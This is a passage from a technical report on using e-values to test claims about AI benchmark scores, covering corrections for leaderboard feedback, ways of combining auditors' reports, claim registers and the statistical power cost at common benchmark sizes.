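An operator might usually reveal nothing but, one time in ten, send the developer the answers to the first ten yes/no items. The mutual information is one bit. When that happens, a guessing model can reach an e-value of 1,024, as in the earlier ten-item example. Dividing by 2 for the one bit leaves 512, which still passes easily. The false claim therefore passes at least 10% of the time, twice the stated error level. The max-information is ten bits, so correcting for it means dividing by 1,024, which reduces the e-value to 1 and the claim fails.

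Dwork and colleagues give a general comparison of max-information and mutual information. Suppose a false result would occur once in a million times if the model were independent of the benchmark items. One bit of max-information between the model and the items can raise that rate to at most two in a million, whereas one bit of mutual information can raise it to about 2.5%.

Rogers and colleagues derive a correction based on mutual information, but it is severe. For one bit of mutual information and an error level of 5%, it requires a p-value of about 7 × 10^−21. The corresponding e-value threshold is about 1.4 × 10^20, compared with 40 for one bit of max-information.

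### Differentially private e-values

An operator who wants to publish e-values could add the noise to the e-values themselves. *Differentially Private E-Values* (Csillag and Mesquita, 2025) shows how to do this without losing validity, by multiplying the e-value by a random positive factor whose average is at most 1. Adding zero-centered noise to the logarithm of the e-value would make this factor average more than 1, so the method shifts the noise downward, by half its variance if the noise is normally distributed.

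Making an e-value private lowers its expected logarithm by a fixed amount that usually doesn't grow with the number of items. On large datasets, private e-values are therefore almost as powerful as ordinary ones. One can still multiply them across independent datasets and convert them to p-values. Averaging two of them from the same data also gives a valid e-value, but it doubles the bound on the privacy loss, which is a drawback on a shared held-out split.

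Csillag and Mesquita built the method to protect sensitive records. In their experiments, they estimate how common diabetes is from private patient data, monitor the risk of a deployed model, and detect phishing attacks. None of the experiments involves a model that developers chose using the same data. A private e-value for such a model still needs the 2^k correction for everything revealed earlier. The method adds a limit on how much this e-value reveals to the next developer.

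That limit is of little use on a small benchmark. In the 500-item test, changing one answer from wrong to right multiplies the e-value by about 1.29, so the version of the method that uses Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than normal noise, needs ε above 0.25. At ε = 0.25, the max-information bound is about 36 bits, although the exact score reveals only nine. Normal noise has no such lower limit on ε, but more privacy still reduces power.

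### Rounding and submission limits

Operators have mostly relied on simpler measures. Blum and Hardt mention limiting the precision of the scores and limiting the rate of resubmission, and call these "poorly understood heuristics". Counting transcripts gives a rough estimate of how much each one helps. The table gives upper limits on the feedback from 100 submissions to a 500-item split, for a developer who wants to make one further claim.

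| What the operator reveals | Bits after 100 submissions |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail, with at most two passes so far | 12 |
| New records in 2-point steps from 60%, at most five | 40 |
| Pass or fail, without a limit on passes | 100 |
| Each score, rounded to a whole point | 666 |
| Each exact score | 897 |
| Right or wrong for every item | 50,000 |

Rounding scores to a whole percentage point removes only a quarter of the bits each score reveals. With 500 items, reporting five decimal places, as Kaggle did, is the same as reporting the exact score. Limiting submissions reduces the total only in proportion to their number, so one submission a week with rounded scores still reveals about 346 bits in a year. A limit per account does little if a company has several accounts or learns from its competitors' published scores.

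Open benchmarks often have public records of each model's result on each item, as do all four benchmarks that Allouah and Duchi attacked. These records let researchers check the scores and study where models fail. But if a later model's developer could have used them, the counting correction leaves no usable evidence about that model.

### Fresh items

Results on items that have produced no feedback need no correction for reuse. An operator can therefore publish detailed results on one part of the benchmark, provided another part stays sealed for testing claims. To use the sealed part, the developer first fixes the model, and the evaluator records the null hypothesis and the bet. The operator then opens the sealed part and scores the model once, using the ordinary e-value threshold of 20.

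The attacks on the four benchmarks show that keeping items in reserve can work well. Nobody consulted the held-out items until the final router was complete, and no router came first on them in any trial. The reserves contained between 408 and 5,438 items.

Each reserve can be used for only one round. Once the operator publishes the result, those items count as reused, at least for every model whose developer could have seen the result. An operator with 2,000 sealed items can divide them into four reserves of 500. To keep the chance of any false claim across all four rounds at 5%, each claim needs an e-value of at least 80. If a developer may retry on the same reserve and learns only that the earlier attempts failed, allowing three attempts raises the threshold for a single round from 20 to 60.

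Several models can share a reserve if the developer finalizes the list of models before opening the reserve. SIREN, an evaluation procedure, similarly freezes its shortlist before the final test. With five models on the list, the developer can announce whichever does best, provided its e-value reaches 100, which is five times the 20 required for a single model. The factor is five because only five models could be announced, however much adaptive searching went into choosing them. If the developer could add a sixth after seeing the results, that model would need the full correction for what those results revealed.

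A steady supply of new items gives the operator more freedom. LiveBench, for example, regularly refreshes its questions, mainly to limit leaks into training data. Suppose an operator adds 100 new items a month and computes each month's e-value from those alone. A model that gets 75 right every month has a monthly e-value of about 1.85. After five months the product is 21.8, the same as for 375 correct out of 500 in a single test. This is optional continuation with fresh data, so the evaluator may stop as soon as the product reaches 20 and may change the bet every month.

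The product of e-values must exclude old items. If the operator replaces 100 of the 500 items each month but keeps reporting an e-value for all 500, the other 400 have already been used to give feedback. The operator can still show a score for the full set, as long as nobody treats it as fresh evidence.

New questions must also come from the same population as the old ones. If one month's questions are easier, the product may reach 20 because the model exceeds 70% only on that month's questions. A product of 20 is therefore evidence only that the model exceeds 70% on at least one month's kind of question. An operator can reduce this risk by collecting a large pool at the start and releasing it in random order, but then the questions are older when released, and the operator has to keep the pool secret for longer.

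The model has to stay the same throughout the five-month test, so a company that revises its model every two months would never finish. The company could instead ask the operator for 500 sealed items at once, but that would use up five months' supply in a day.

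## Combining reports from many developers and auditors

An operator who limits feedback, or corrects for it, can obtain individually valid e-values. A busy benchmark produces many of them. Several auditors may test the same model, and the operator may have to decide on claims about a hundred models. Valid e-values are much easier to combine than p-values, provided that nobody hides unfavorable reports.

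### Several auditors, the same items

Two auditors test the claim that a model exceeds 70%. They use the same 500 items but different bets, and they report e-values of 12 and 30. The average is 21, so the claim passes at the 5% level. Their product, 360, is not a valid e-value, because one lucky draw of items raises both reported values.

The error is easiest to calculate when both auditors bet on 75%. They then report the same e-value, and the product is its square. For a model whose true rate is exactly 70%, each item multiplies this square on average by

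0.70 × (0.75/0.70)² + 0.30 × (0.25/0.30)² ≈ 1.0119.

Over 500 items, that compounds to an average of about 370, whereas a valid e-value can average at most 1. With two auditors, the threshold is conservative enough to keep the model's pass rate within 5% at the 5% level, but at the 1% level the model would pass about 1.7% of the time. If ten auditors made the same bet and multiplied their results, it would pass the 5% test about 9% of the time.

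If the auditors' reports may be dependent, no valid rule that treats the auditors alike can combine e-values of 12 and 30 into more than 21. Ramdas and Wang prove this in general, and an example with these two numbers shows why. Suppose the claim is false, and that with probability 1/21 the auditors report 12 and 30, in random order. Otherwise both report 0. Each auditor's e-value then averages 21 × 1/21 = 1, so both are valid. Any rule that turned 12 and 30 into more than 21 would average more than 1 here and so would not be valid. For example, the product is 360 when they report 12 and 30, so it averages about 17.

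An operator who trusts one auditor more can use unequal weights, as long as the weights are fixed before the operator sees the reports. If the operator instead gives all the weight to whichever of two e-values turns out larger, that e-value would have to reach 40, because the larger of two e-values can average as much as 2.

Vovk and Wang point out in *Confidence and discoveries with e-values* that p-values are harder to combine than e-values. The simplest rule that is valid however the p-values depend on each other is to multiply the smallest one by the number of auditors. If two auditors both find a p-value of 0.03, the combined value is 0.06 and the claim fails, although either report alone would support it. Two e-values of 25 have an average of 25, so the claim still passes.

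Averaging two e-values of 12 also gives only 12. When auditors agree on the same items, readers learn that both tested the right version of the model, graded the answers properly and did the arithmetic correctly. This is useful because such mistakes are common. Their agreement adds little evidence about new items, since both auditors used the same sample of 500, and none if the model always gives the same answers.

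### Several auditors, fresh items

If the auditor who found an e-value of 30 had drawn 500 new items, this would be optional continuation, and the product of 360 would be a valid e-value.

Sets of reports often mix the two cases. Suppose the e-values of 12 and 30 come from shared items, and a third auditor finds an e-value of 3 on fresh ones. The evaluator can average the first two and multiply the result by the third, which gives 21 × 3 = 63. If two samples partly overlap, an auditor can recompute one e-value without the shared items and then multiply it by the other.

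Even with fresh items, one poor result can cancel several good ones when e-values are multiplied. Ramdas and Wang show that, among the exact rules they consider, the product has the largest variance when the claim is false. A compromise for independent e-values is to average the products of all pairs. Three auditors with e-values of 30, 4 and 0.2 would get 24 from the full product, 11.4 from the plain average, and 42.3 from the average over pairs. The evaluator has to choose the method beforehand, because picking the largest of the three results afterwards would be another form of selection.

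This assumes that the auditors tested the same null hypothesis. If they used different prompts or different versions of the model, a large average e-value is evidence only that at least one of their claims is true.

### A fixed list of models

An operator deciding on several models at once needs a rule for each claim. Suppose five developers finished their models before anyone used the held-out split, and the e-values are 120, 60, 40, 9 and 2.

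The Bonferroni correction requires each e-value to reach 20 × 5 = 100, which keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. Only the model with an e-value of 120 meets this threshold.

The e-Holm rule gives the same guarantee and never accepts fewer claims. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (Hartog and Lei, 2026) derives it from a general method called closed testing. To test a claim, the operator averages the e-values in each group of claims that includes it. The claim passes only if every average is at least 20. For the model with an e-value of 60, the lowest average comes from grouping it with the models that have 9 and 2. That average is 23.7, so the claim passes. For the model with 40, the same grouping gives 17, so the claim fails.

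The rule works because the operator can accept a false claim only if the average for the group containing exactly the false claims has reached 20. Nobody knows which group that is, but its average is a valid e-value, so it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time.

The e-BH rule, which Wang and Ramdas introduced in 2022, controls the false discovery rate instead. The operator ranks the K claims by e-value and finds the largest k for which the k-th highest e-value is at least 20 × K/k. The top k claims pass. With five models, the thresholds are 100 for the highest e-value, 50 for the next, and then 33.3, 25 and 20. The third-highest e-value is 40, which is above 33.3, and the fourth is 9, which is below both remaining thresholds, so three models pass.

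| E-value | Lowest group average | Bonferroni | e-Holm | e-BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 42.8 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 60 | 23.7 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 40 | 17.0 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 9 | 5.5 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 2 | 2.0 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The guarantee for e-BH also has a short proof. If k claims pass, each false one among them adds 1/k to the share of accepted claims that are false. Its e-value is at least 20 × K/k, so 1/k is at most that e-value divided by 20 × K. There are at most K false claims, and the expected e-value of each is at most 1, so the expected share is at most 1/20. This proof holds however the reports depend on one another.

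The corresponding rule for p-values, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, needs independent or positively dependent p-values. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version allows any dependence but divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, which grows like the logarithm of K. This divisor is 2.3 for five claims, 5.2 for a hundred and 9.8 for ten thousand.

E-values avoid this penalty, but they may have less power to begin with. Hartog and Lei caution that when the sample size is fixed and good p-values exist, even the best e-values can be much less powerful, and the advantage in combining them generally doesn't make up for the loss. A benchmark with 500 right-or-wrong items meets both conditions.

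### A stream of claims

A leaderboard rarely has a fixed list, because new models keep arriving and nobody knows how many there will be. The e-LOND rule of Xu and Ramdas handles such a stream. The operator first fixes weights that add up to at most 1, one for each position in the stream. The t-th claim passes if its e-value reaches

20 / (weight of position t × (number of claims accepted so far + 1)).

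The false discovery rate stays at or below 5% at every point in the stream. The threshold falls with each acceptance because one more false claim makes up a smaller share of a longer list of accepted claims.

In their simulations, Xu and Ramdas use the weights 1/(t(t+1)), which are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. The first claim then needs an e-value of 40. For the hundredth claim, the weight is 1/10,100, so the threshold is 20 × 10,100 = 202,000 if no earlier claim has passed. If 50 earlier claims have passed, the threshold is 202,000/51, or about 3,960.

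The requirement is that severe partly because the weights must cover an endless stream of claims. These weights give half of the total to the first claim and less than 1% to all claims after the hundredth combined. An operator who plans to retire the held-out split after 100 claims can give each a weight of 1/100. The hundredth claim would then need an e-value of at least 2,000 if no earlier claims had been accepted, or about 39 if fifty had.

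For p-values under arbitrary dependence, the matching rule is r-LOND, which again adds the logarithmic penalty, a factor of 5.2 at the hundredth claim. Xu and Ramdas prove that e-LOND accepts every claim r-LOND would accept if the p-values are the reciprocals of the e-values. In their simulations, with 1,000 hypotheses and 200 observations for each, e-LOND also found more true effects than r-LOND. However, they computed the p-values from the same kind of betting process as the e-values, so the comparison leaves out the more powerful p-values available for a test with a fixed sample size.

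Suppose the hundredth claim is that a model exceeds 70% on 500 items, and no earlier claim has passed. In a calculation made for this report, the model needs 398 correct answers under r-LOND with the exact binomial p-value. Under e-LOND it needs 399 with a bet on 80% accuracy, and 412 with a bet on 75%. In this example, the penalty for p-values and the conservatism of e-values roughly cancel if the evaluator guesses the right bet, and otherwise the p-value does better.

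Xu and Ramdas also propose a randomized version that multiplies each threshold by a random number between 0 and 1. An e-value at half the usual threshold then passes half the time. The guarantee still holds, and the rule accepts more true claims, but two operators with identical scores could reach different decisions. On a leaderboard, the operator would have to draw the number only once and publicly. Otherwise, a disappointed developer could ask for another draw.

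Because e-LOND does not cover adaptively chosen hypotheses, a model developed using earlier scores still needs the correction for feedback before its e-value is added to the stream.

### Choosing the error level afterwards

Grünwald proved that e-values, unlike p-values, also let an operator choose the error level after seeing the results. Researchers commonly do this with p-values anyway, calling a result significant at the 1% level if the p-value is at most 0.01, and at the 5% level if it is between 0.01 and 0.05. Koning (2025), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, measures the resulting error by dividing the actual chance of a false acceptance, given the level chosen, by that level. He calls this ratio the size distortion. When the null hypothesis is true, the researcher picks 1% only after the p-value has already passed, so the chance of a false acceptance is 100%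 and the distortion is 100. Otherwise the researcher picks 5%, and the distortion is 0.81. Since the 1% case occurs one time in a hundred, the average distortion is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0.81, or about 1.8.

With e-values, this average never exceeds 1, however the operator picks the level. Koning also proves the converse, that every p-value with this property is one divided by an e-value. Ramdas and Wang explain that an e-value of 25 supports a claim at 5% or at 4%, whichever the reader prefers, while a p-value of 0.04 supports it at 5% only if someone fixed that level beforehand.

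The guarantee is an average over all outcomes, which is easy to misread. Suppose an operator labels claims "accepted at 5%" when the e-value is between 20 and 100, and "accepted at 1%" when it is 100 or more. For a false claim, the guarantee is that

20 × P(gets the 5% label) + 100 × P(gets the 1% label) ≤ 1.

If a false claim has a 0.5% chance of getting the 1% label, it can have at most a 2.5% chance of getting the 5% label. In effect, a mistake at the 1% level counts as much as five at the 5% level. *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* describes this as limiting a risk instead of an error probability, and warns readers not to expect the share of errors over many studies to match the level. So the operator cannot say that only 1% of the claims with the 1% label are false. Koning finds that requiring the error rate to hold separately for each chosen level leaves no useful tests.

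Hartog and Lei extend the averaged guarantee to lists of claims and show that the ordinary Holm procedure for p-values lacks it. In the example with five models, the lowest group average for the top model was 42.8, so the operator may report that model's claim as accepted at the 2.3% level.

An operator could also publish e-values without setting a threshold. Vovk and Wang interpret e-values using the statistician Harold Jeffreys's scale, on which 10 to about 32 is strong evidence and anything above 100 is decisive. This suits readers who want to weigh the evidence, but a leaderboard that lists claims as accepted still needs a threshold.

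### Unpublished reports

Every rule so far assumes that the evaluator has all the e-values, or at least that nobody removed any because of their size. If auditors publish only e-values of 5 or more, the published ones average at least 5 even when every claim is false, so they are no longer e-values. Averaging them does not correct the problem.

Suppose twenty auditors each use 500 fresh items to test the claim that a model's true rate exceeds 70%, when it is exactly 70%. If each auditor bets on 75%, each has a 0.8% chance of reaching an e-value of 20. If only those who reach 20 publish, readers will see at least one report supporting the claim about 14% of the time and will never see one against it.

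Koning lists this "file-drawer problem" among the harms of a fixed error level, since researchers have little reason to publish a p-value above it. E-values give them somewhat more reason to publish. An e-value of 8 falls short of 20, but another auditor can test fresh items and multiply it by the new e-value. A company that advertises a model would still gain little from publishing an 8.

Readers who know how many tests took place can still protect themselves by counting each missing report as an e-value of 0. This is always valid, because lowering an e-value cannot raise its expected value. If only one of twenty auditors publishes a result, and its e-value is 30, the average across all twenty is 1.5. Multiplying e-values works poorly when reports are missing, because a single 0 makes the whole product 0.

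Missing reports also distort the rules for testing many claims together. Bonferroni, e-Holm and e-BH all depend on the number of claims, and e-LOND depends on each claim's place in the stream. If 60 of the first 99 tests go unreported, the hundredth claim appears to be the fortieth, and its e-LOND threshold drops from 202,000 to 32,800 when no earlier claim has been accepted.

### What a claim register must record

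An operator can close these gaps with a claim register, a public list of every test run on the held-out split, including tests with unpublished results. Each entry has to exist before scoring starts, because an auditor who registers tests afterwards can leave out those with bad results.

| Entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every run, including failed and withdrawn ones | Readers average only the favorable reports and miscount the claims |
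| Null hypothesis, with the model version, prompt and number of attempts | The developer adjusts the claim to fit the scores |
| Bet, and any weights for combining reports | The evaluator picks the bet that suits the result |
| Items used | Readers multiply e-values that share items |
| Feedback the developer could have received | The evaluator skips the correction for reuse, or makes it too small |

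The feedback entry is the hardest to fill in accurately. A developer may have read a competitor's scores without recording it, or may not remember which ones mattered. It is safest to assume that the developer saw everything that was public when the model was finished, plus any private results the operator sent.

Publishing the register can itself cause reuse, because exact e-values reveal as much as exact scores do. The operator can avoid this by publishing each entry immediately but keeping its e-value sealed until it retires the held-out split. Until then, the operator computes the averages and announces only whether a claim passed.

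A register is easiest to keep when only the operator holds the items, because every run then goes through the operator's system. If auditors have their own copies or the items are public, anyone who has the items can run a test without it being recorded. An operator that controls every run may still prefer to keep some results private, as Chatbot Arena does when it shares private test results only with the model's provider. The operator could still publish the number of private runs, which is enough for readers to enter a zero for each missing result.

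### Auditors who choose test cases as they go

Auditors often lack the resources to score hundreds of cases, so they look for weaknesses with a few dozen and choose each new case based on earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) gives e-processes for this kind of work. The claim concerns a failure mode rather than an average score. A failure mode is a group of inputs, making up at least a stated share of all inputs, on which the system's success rate falls below a target.

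The audit tests two null hypotheses at the same time. The first is that the system has no failure mode, and rejecting it means that the system fails the audit. The second is that the auditor's search strategy will settle on a failure mode within a set number of observations, and rejecting it means that the system passes. Both tests can use the ordinary threshold of 20 without a Bonferroni correction, because the two hypotheses cannot both be true.

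At each step, the auditor picks a group of inputs, draws a new case from it and bets that the system will do badly. Suppose the target accuracy is 85% and the auditor bets that it is 60%. A wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.40/0.15, or about 2.7, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.60/0.85, or about 0.7. Four wrong answers in a row turn $1 into about $51, which is enough to fail the system.

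In one experiment, the researchers simulated a model's right and wrong answers to 448 graduate-level science questions and gave it a weakness in chemistry. An auditor who already knew about the weakness could detect it with 15 to 25 questions. Auditors who had to find it needed more questions, and those who followed a sampling plan fixed in advance often passed the flawed model. A pass therefore depends on how well the auditor searches.

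These audits use a new observation at each step, and in the science experiment each question leaves the pool once the auditor has used it. The system also stays the same throughout. Earlier results influence which case comes next, but the method needs no correction for this feedback because each bet in the e-process is fair given everything already seen. This does not justify reusing a held-out split for a succession of models, where the data are not new and the system changes.

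If two auditors search the same pool of questions for failures in the same system, their e-values may depend on each other, so an evaluator should average them. If the developer then uses the failures they found to repair the system, the next audit needs questions that neither auditor has used.

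## What the guarantee costs at common benchmark sizes

The threshold of 20 and the correction for feedback guard against false claims, but they also make true claims more likely to fail the test. The size of this effect depends mainly on the number of items and on how far the model's true rate is above the claimed level. Figures below without a named source are original calculations that assume independent items scored right or wrong.

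### How fast evidence grows

Because an e-value is a product over items, its logarithm is a sum. Suppose the null rate is p, the true rate is q, and the evaluator bets on q. Each item then adds on average

D(q, p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

to the logarithm of the e-value. This quantity is the relative entropy between the two rates, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. After n items, the expected log evidence is n × D(q, p). Ramdas and Wang call the expected logarithm "e-power" and prove that, for two given rates, no other e-value has more of it than the likelihood ratio.

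For 75% against 70%, D is about 0.00616 per item. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.00, so reaching the threshold takes about 486 items on average. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (2026) proves that, for a test that stops as soon as it reaches its threshold, the expected number of items is the logarithm of the threshold divided by the evidence per item, plus a smaller term.

The same formula shows why betting on too high a rate can shrink the e-value. If the evaluator bets on a rate r when the true rate is q, each item adds D(q, p) − D(q, r) to the log e-value on average. For a bet on 80% when the true rate is 75%, the second term is 0.0074, which is larger than the first term, 0.0062.

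The evidence per item grows roughly with the square of the gap between the true rate and the null rate. For a true rate of 80% against a null rate of 70%, it is 0.0257, about four times the value for 75% against 70%, and the expected log evidence reaches the threshold after 116 items. A 5-point gap takes about 600 items when the null rate is 50% but about 180 when it is 90%, because scores vary less near the top of the scale.

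### Power compared with a standard test

On 500 items, the e-value test passes a claim of more than 70% accuracy if the model gets at least 375 answers correct. A model with a true rate of 75% does this about 52% of the time. A standard one-sided test, which passes the claim when the exact binomial p-value is at most 0.05, requires only 368 correct answers and passes the same model about 78% of the time. Betting on a different single success rate would not lower the e-value test's pass mark below 375.

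Both tests rank the possible scores in the same order and differ only in their thresholds. At 368 correct answers the e-value is about 3.75, so an evaluator who commits to one look at 500 items could use that value as the threshold and recover the standard test. Ramdas and Wang describe such lower thresholds for cases in which the e-value's distribution under the null hypothesis is known. The threshold of 20 doesn't require that knowledge, and it stays valid for averages of e-values and for tests that stop early.

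Reaching 80% power takes about 940 items with the e-value and a little over 500 with the standard test. Part of the difference comes from betting on 75%, which is best for growth but not for power at this size. Betting on 74% lowers the pass mark slightly, so about 880 items are enough.

The loss of power is worst on small benchmarks. On 198 items, the bet on 75% has 12% power against a model with that true rate, and the best single bet has 21%, compared with 44% for the standard test. The difference between the tests matters much less when the gap is 10 points. On 500 items, a model with a true rate of 80% passes the e-value test about 98% of the time and the standard test almost always.

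The relative cost also shrinks as the threshold rises. With 100 claims about models fixed in advance, the Bonferroni correction requires an e-value of 2,000 or a p-value of 0.0005. For a model with a true rate of 75%, an even chance of passing then takes about 1,230 items with the e-value and about 900 with the p-value. For a single claim the figures are 486 and about 230. The e-value therefore needs 2.1 times as many items for one claim but only 1.4 times as many for a hundred. This ratio is roughly

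2 · ln(1/α) / z²,

where z is the normal distribution's critical value at error level α, such as 1.645 for 5%. It approaches 1 as α gets smaller. Even so, strict thresholds are expensive in absolute terms. The hundredth claim in an e-LOND stream with no earlier acceptances needs an e-value of 202,000, which takes about 1,980 items.

### How much feedback a benchmark can pay for

Each bit of feedback doubles the required e-value, which adds 0.693 to its natural logarithm. An evaluator therefore needs about 112 more items per bit for a 5-point gap and 27 more for a 10-point gap. For a given number of items, the table shows the number of bits at which a true claim has a 50% chance of passing. The null rate is 70% throughout.

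| Items | 5-point gap, e-value | 5-point gap, p-value | 10-point gap, e-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | None | None | 3.0 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 33 |
| 2,500 | 18 | 22 | 88 |
| 12,000 | 102 | 107 | 441 |

With a 5-point gap, the e-value on a 500-item benchmark is too small to allow for even one earlier yes/no reply. With 1,000 items, it can allow for four such replies but not for one exact score, which takes about 10 bits. With 2,500 items it can allow for one earlier exact score, and with 12,000 it can allow for seven.

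A benchmark of a given size can support more submissions if it gives less feedback. Pass/fail replies to 100 submissions, with at most two passes so far, reveal 12 bits, and 2,500 items are enough for that. The leaderboard that shows only new records, at most five of them, reveals 40 bits and would need about 5,000 items. If the number of passes is unlimited, 12,000 items are barely enough for pass/fail replies to 100 submissions.

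An even chance of detecting a real gap is not much for a developer to rely on. Raising the power to 80%, with the same bet and a 5-point gap, lowers the budgets to 0.4 bits at 1,000 items, 11 bits at 2,500 and 88 bits at 12,000.

In every row where both methods allow some feedback, the p-value allows between 2.6 and about 5 bits more than the e-value. That difference is decisive on a small benchmark but hardly matters on a large one. At 500 items, the p-value allows two pass/fail replies that the e-value does not.

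Some named benchmarks give a sense of scale, though only their sizes matter here. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, which allows 7.4 bits to be revealed at a 5-point gap. The LiveBench results that Allouah and Duchi attacked cover 612 items, which allows 1.1 bits. Publishing a single exact score would exceed either limit. The sentiment benchmark SST-2, with a pool of 68,221 items in *CELEUS*, would allow about 600 bits.

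### Paired comparisons

When a claim compares two models on the same items, the number of items needed depends on how often exactly one model is right. Suppose model A is right on 75% of new items and model B on 70%. If their mistakes are unrelated, exactly one of them is right on 40% of items, and it is A in 56% of those cases. The log evidence then needs about 960 items on average to reach the threshold. With the same accuracies, it needs about 470 if exactly one model is right on 20% of items, and about 230 if that happens on only 10%.

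The gap is 5 points in all three cases. When the models disagree on fewer items, A must win a larger share of those items to produce the same gap, and a more lopsided split gives more evidence per item. Successive versions of one model usually agree on most items, so testing a claim of improvement over the previous version often takes fewer items than testing a claim about a fixed level.

*Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) applies paired e-processes to two pairs of older language models on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark. For each pair, it divides the items into ten groups and scores 161 items per group. The larger model was ahead in all twenty comparisons, but that is a much weaker result than an e-value of 20. If the 161 items are independent and the models disagree on a fifth of them, a model needs a true lead of about 8.5 points for an even chance of reaching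 that threshold.

### Early stopping

An evaluator who scores items in random order can check the e-value after each one and pass the claim as soon as the e-value reaches 20. For the 70% claim, if the model's true rate is 75%, this raises power on 500 items from 52% to about 65% without raising the error level.

With a limit of 700 items, power reaches about 80%, and a test of such a model ends after about 410 items on average, fewer than the standard test needs for the same power. The saving applies to true claims. A test of a false claim usually runs to the limit because the capital rarely reaches 20.

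*Safe Testing* reports a similar pattern for the t-test, which compares means when the variance is unknown. The e-value needs more data than the classical test in the worst case, but hardly more on average when the effect is real. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) explains that fast growth is the right goal for such tests because the e-value whose logarithm grows fastest also minimizes the expected amount of data needed to reject the null hypothesis.

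On a held-out split, early stopping also saves items. If the operator stops after 410 of 700 items, the other 290 remain unused and can test a later claim. But the operator should announce only that the claim passed, because the exact stopping point could reveal up to about 7.5 bits about the scored items, instead of the one bit revealed by announcing only whether it passed.

Evaluation can be shortened least when models are close, and those are the comparisons people care about most. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten language-model benchmarks, notes that separating close models may require almost the full benchmark. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) used recorded answers from 395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Halfway through MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, its method had certified half of the 190 pairwise orderings among the twenty best models.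 Evaluation could stop early for most of the 395 models because they were far from the top three.

#### Choosing which items to score

Two recent methods try to save more by choosing informative items instead of random ones. CELEUS uses a smaller model's predictions to fill in for items it has not scored, and it scores uncertain items more often. To obtain a confidence interval 5 points wide, it needed these numbers of items:

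| Pool | Items in pool | Random-sampling e-process | CELEUS | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,156 | 54% |
| MMLU | 115,700 | 8,144 | 3,242 | 60% |
| AG News | 127,600 | 15,336 | 5,840 | 62% |

The comparison is with another e-process, not with a fixed-size test. Hoeffding's inequality, which is itself conservative, gives an interval of the same width from 2,951 items if the evaluator fixes that number in advance. CELEUS avoids many of the extra items that continuous checking requires, but it does not need fewer items than this simple fixed-size method on any of the three pools.

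It also runs the model on every item in the pool before choosing which answers to grade, so it reduces only the amount of grading. This helps when people judge the answers but makes little difference when the operator already has an answer key.

CELEUS doesn't help with small benchmarks at this precision. To support a conclusion about new items, it widens its interval to account for the pool being only a sample. With the error split used in the experiments, this widening alone exceeds 5 points for any pool of fewer than about 3,500 items, even if the evaluator scores all of them.

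In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) study a fixed list of 500 questions and use earlier models' answers to predict which questions will be informative. They report no overall percentage saving. In their simulations, no selection rule was best everywhere, and choosing questions uniformly at random was often competitive. Some runs used all 500 questions without reaching the desired precision.

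This is partly because, when a rule rarely selects a question, that question's result must count heavily when it is selected. The evaluator then has to make smaller bets to keep the capital from becoming negative, so evidence accumulates more slowly. Predictions also help less when the new model differs from the earlier ones, which is likely if the new model is a real advance.

### Converting p-values to e-values

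An auditor who has only a p-value loses more power by converting it to an e-value. One common rule sets the e-value to 1/(2√p), so an e-value of 20 requires a p-value of 1/1,600, or about 0.0006. Another rule that Ramdas and Wang list, 1/√p − 1, requires a p-value of 1/441, or about 0.0023. The table compares the options on 500 items for a model with a true rate of 75%.

| Method | Correct answers needed | Power |
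|---|---|---|
| Standard test, p-value at most 0.05 | 368 | 78% |
| E-value from a bet on 75% | 375 | 52% |
| P-value converted by 1/√p − 1 | 380 | 32% |
| P-value converted by 1/(2√p) | 383 | 22% |

A general conversion rule has to be valid for p-values from any test, so it cannot concentrate its bet on the scores a good model is likely to get. Grünwald gives a textbook example in which converting the best test's p-value requires about 3.0 times more data, and advises designing the e-value directly for the problem. An auditor who still has the number of correct answers should compute the e-value from that count, provided the bet was fixed beforehand.

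### Avoiding the loss with all-or-nothing e-values

The loss of power arguably depends on which e-value is used. One option is an e-value that equals 20 when the standard test passes the claim and 0 otherwise. When the claim is false, the test passes it at most 5% of the time, so this e-value averages at most 0.05 × 20 = 1. It reaches the threshold exactly when the standard test passes the claim, so it has the same 78% power. Ramdas and Wang call this an all-or-nothing e-value and conclude that using e-values does not by itself reduce power.

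The objection is correct for a single decision at a fixed error level. Koning (2024), in *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing*, puts the two kinds of e-value in one framework by replacing power with the expected usefulness of the evidence. The best e-value is the standard test if only reaching the threshold is useful, and the one that grows fastest if usefulness increases with the logarithm of the evidence.

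An all-or-nothing e-value, though, loses most of the properties that made e-values attractive on a shared benchmark. A model with 367 correct answers gets 0, and multiplying by e-values from later tests still gives 0. The bet on 75% gives the same model an e-value of 2.9, so a second test on fresh items would need an e-value of only about 6.9 for the product to reach 20.

All-or-nothing e-values also lose information about strong results. A model with 390 correct answers has a graded e-value of 946, which still passes after a correction for five bits of feedback. Its all-or-nothing e-value is 20, which the same correction reduces to 0.6. If two auditors use all-or-nothing e-values on different samples and only one test passes, the average of the two e-values is 10 and the claim fails. *Bentkus-type asymptotic e-values* (2026) points out that an all-or-nothing e-value never rejects the null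 hypothesis if the final error level is even slightly stricter than planned.

The evaluator can build the correction into the e-value if the amount of feedback is known beforehand. For two bits of feedback, the e-value equals 80 when the p-value is at most 0.0125 and 0 otherwise. On 500 items, this has about 56% power against a true rate of 75%, compared with 29% for the bet on 75% under the same correction. It is the corrected p-value test written as an e-value, and it suits an operator who plans a single test and knows the amount of feedback in advance.

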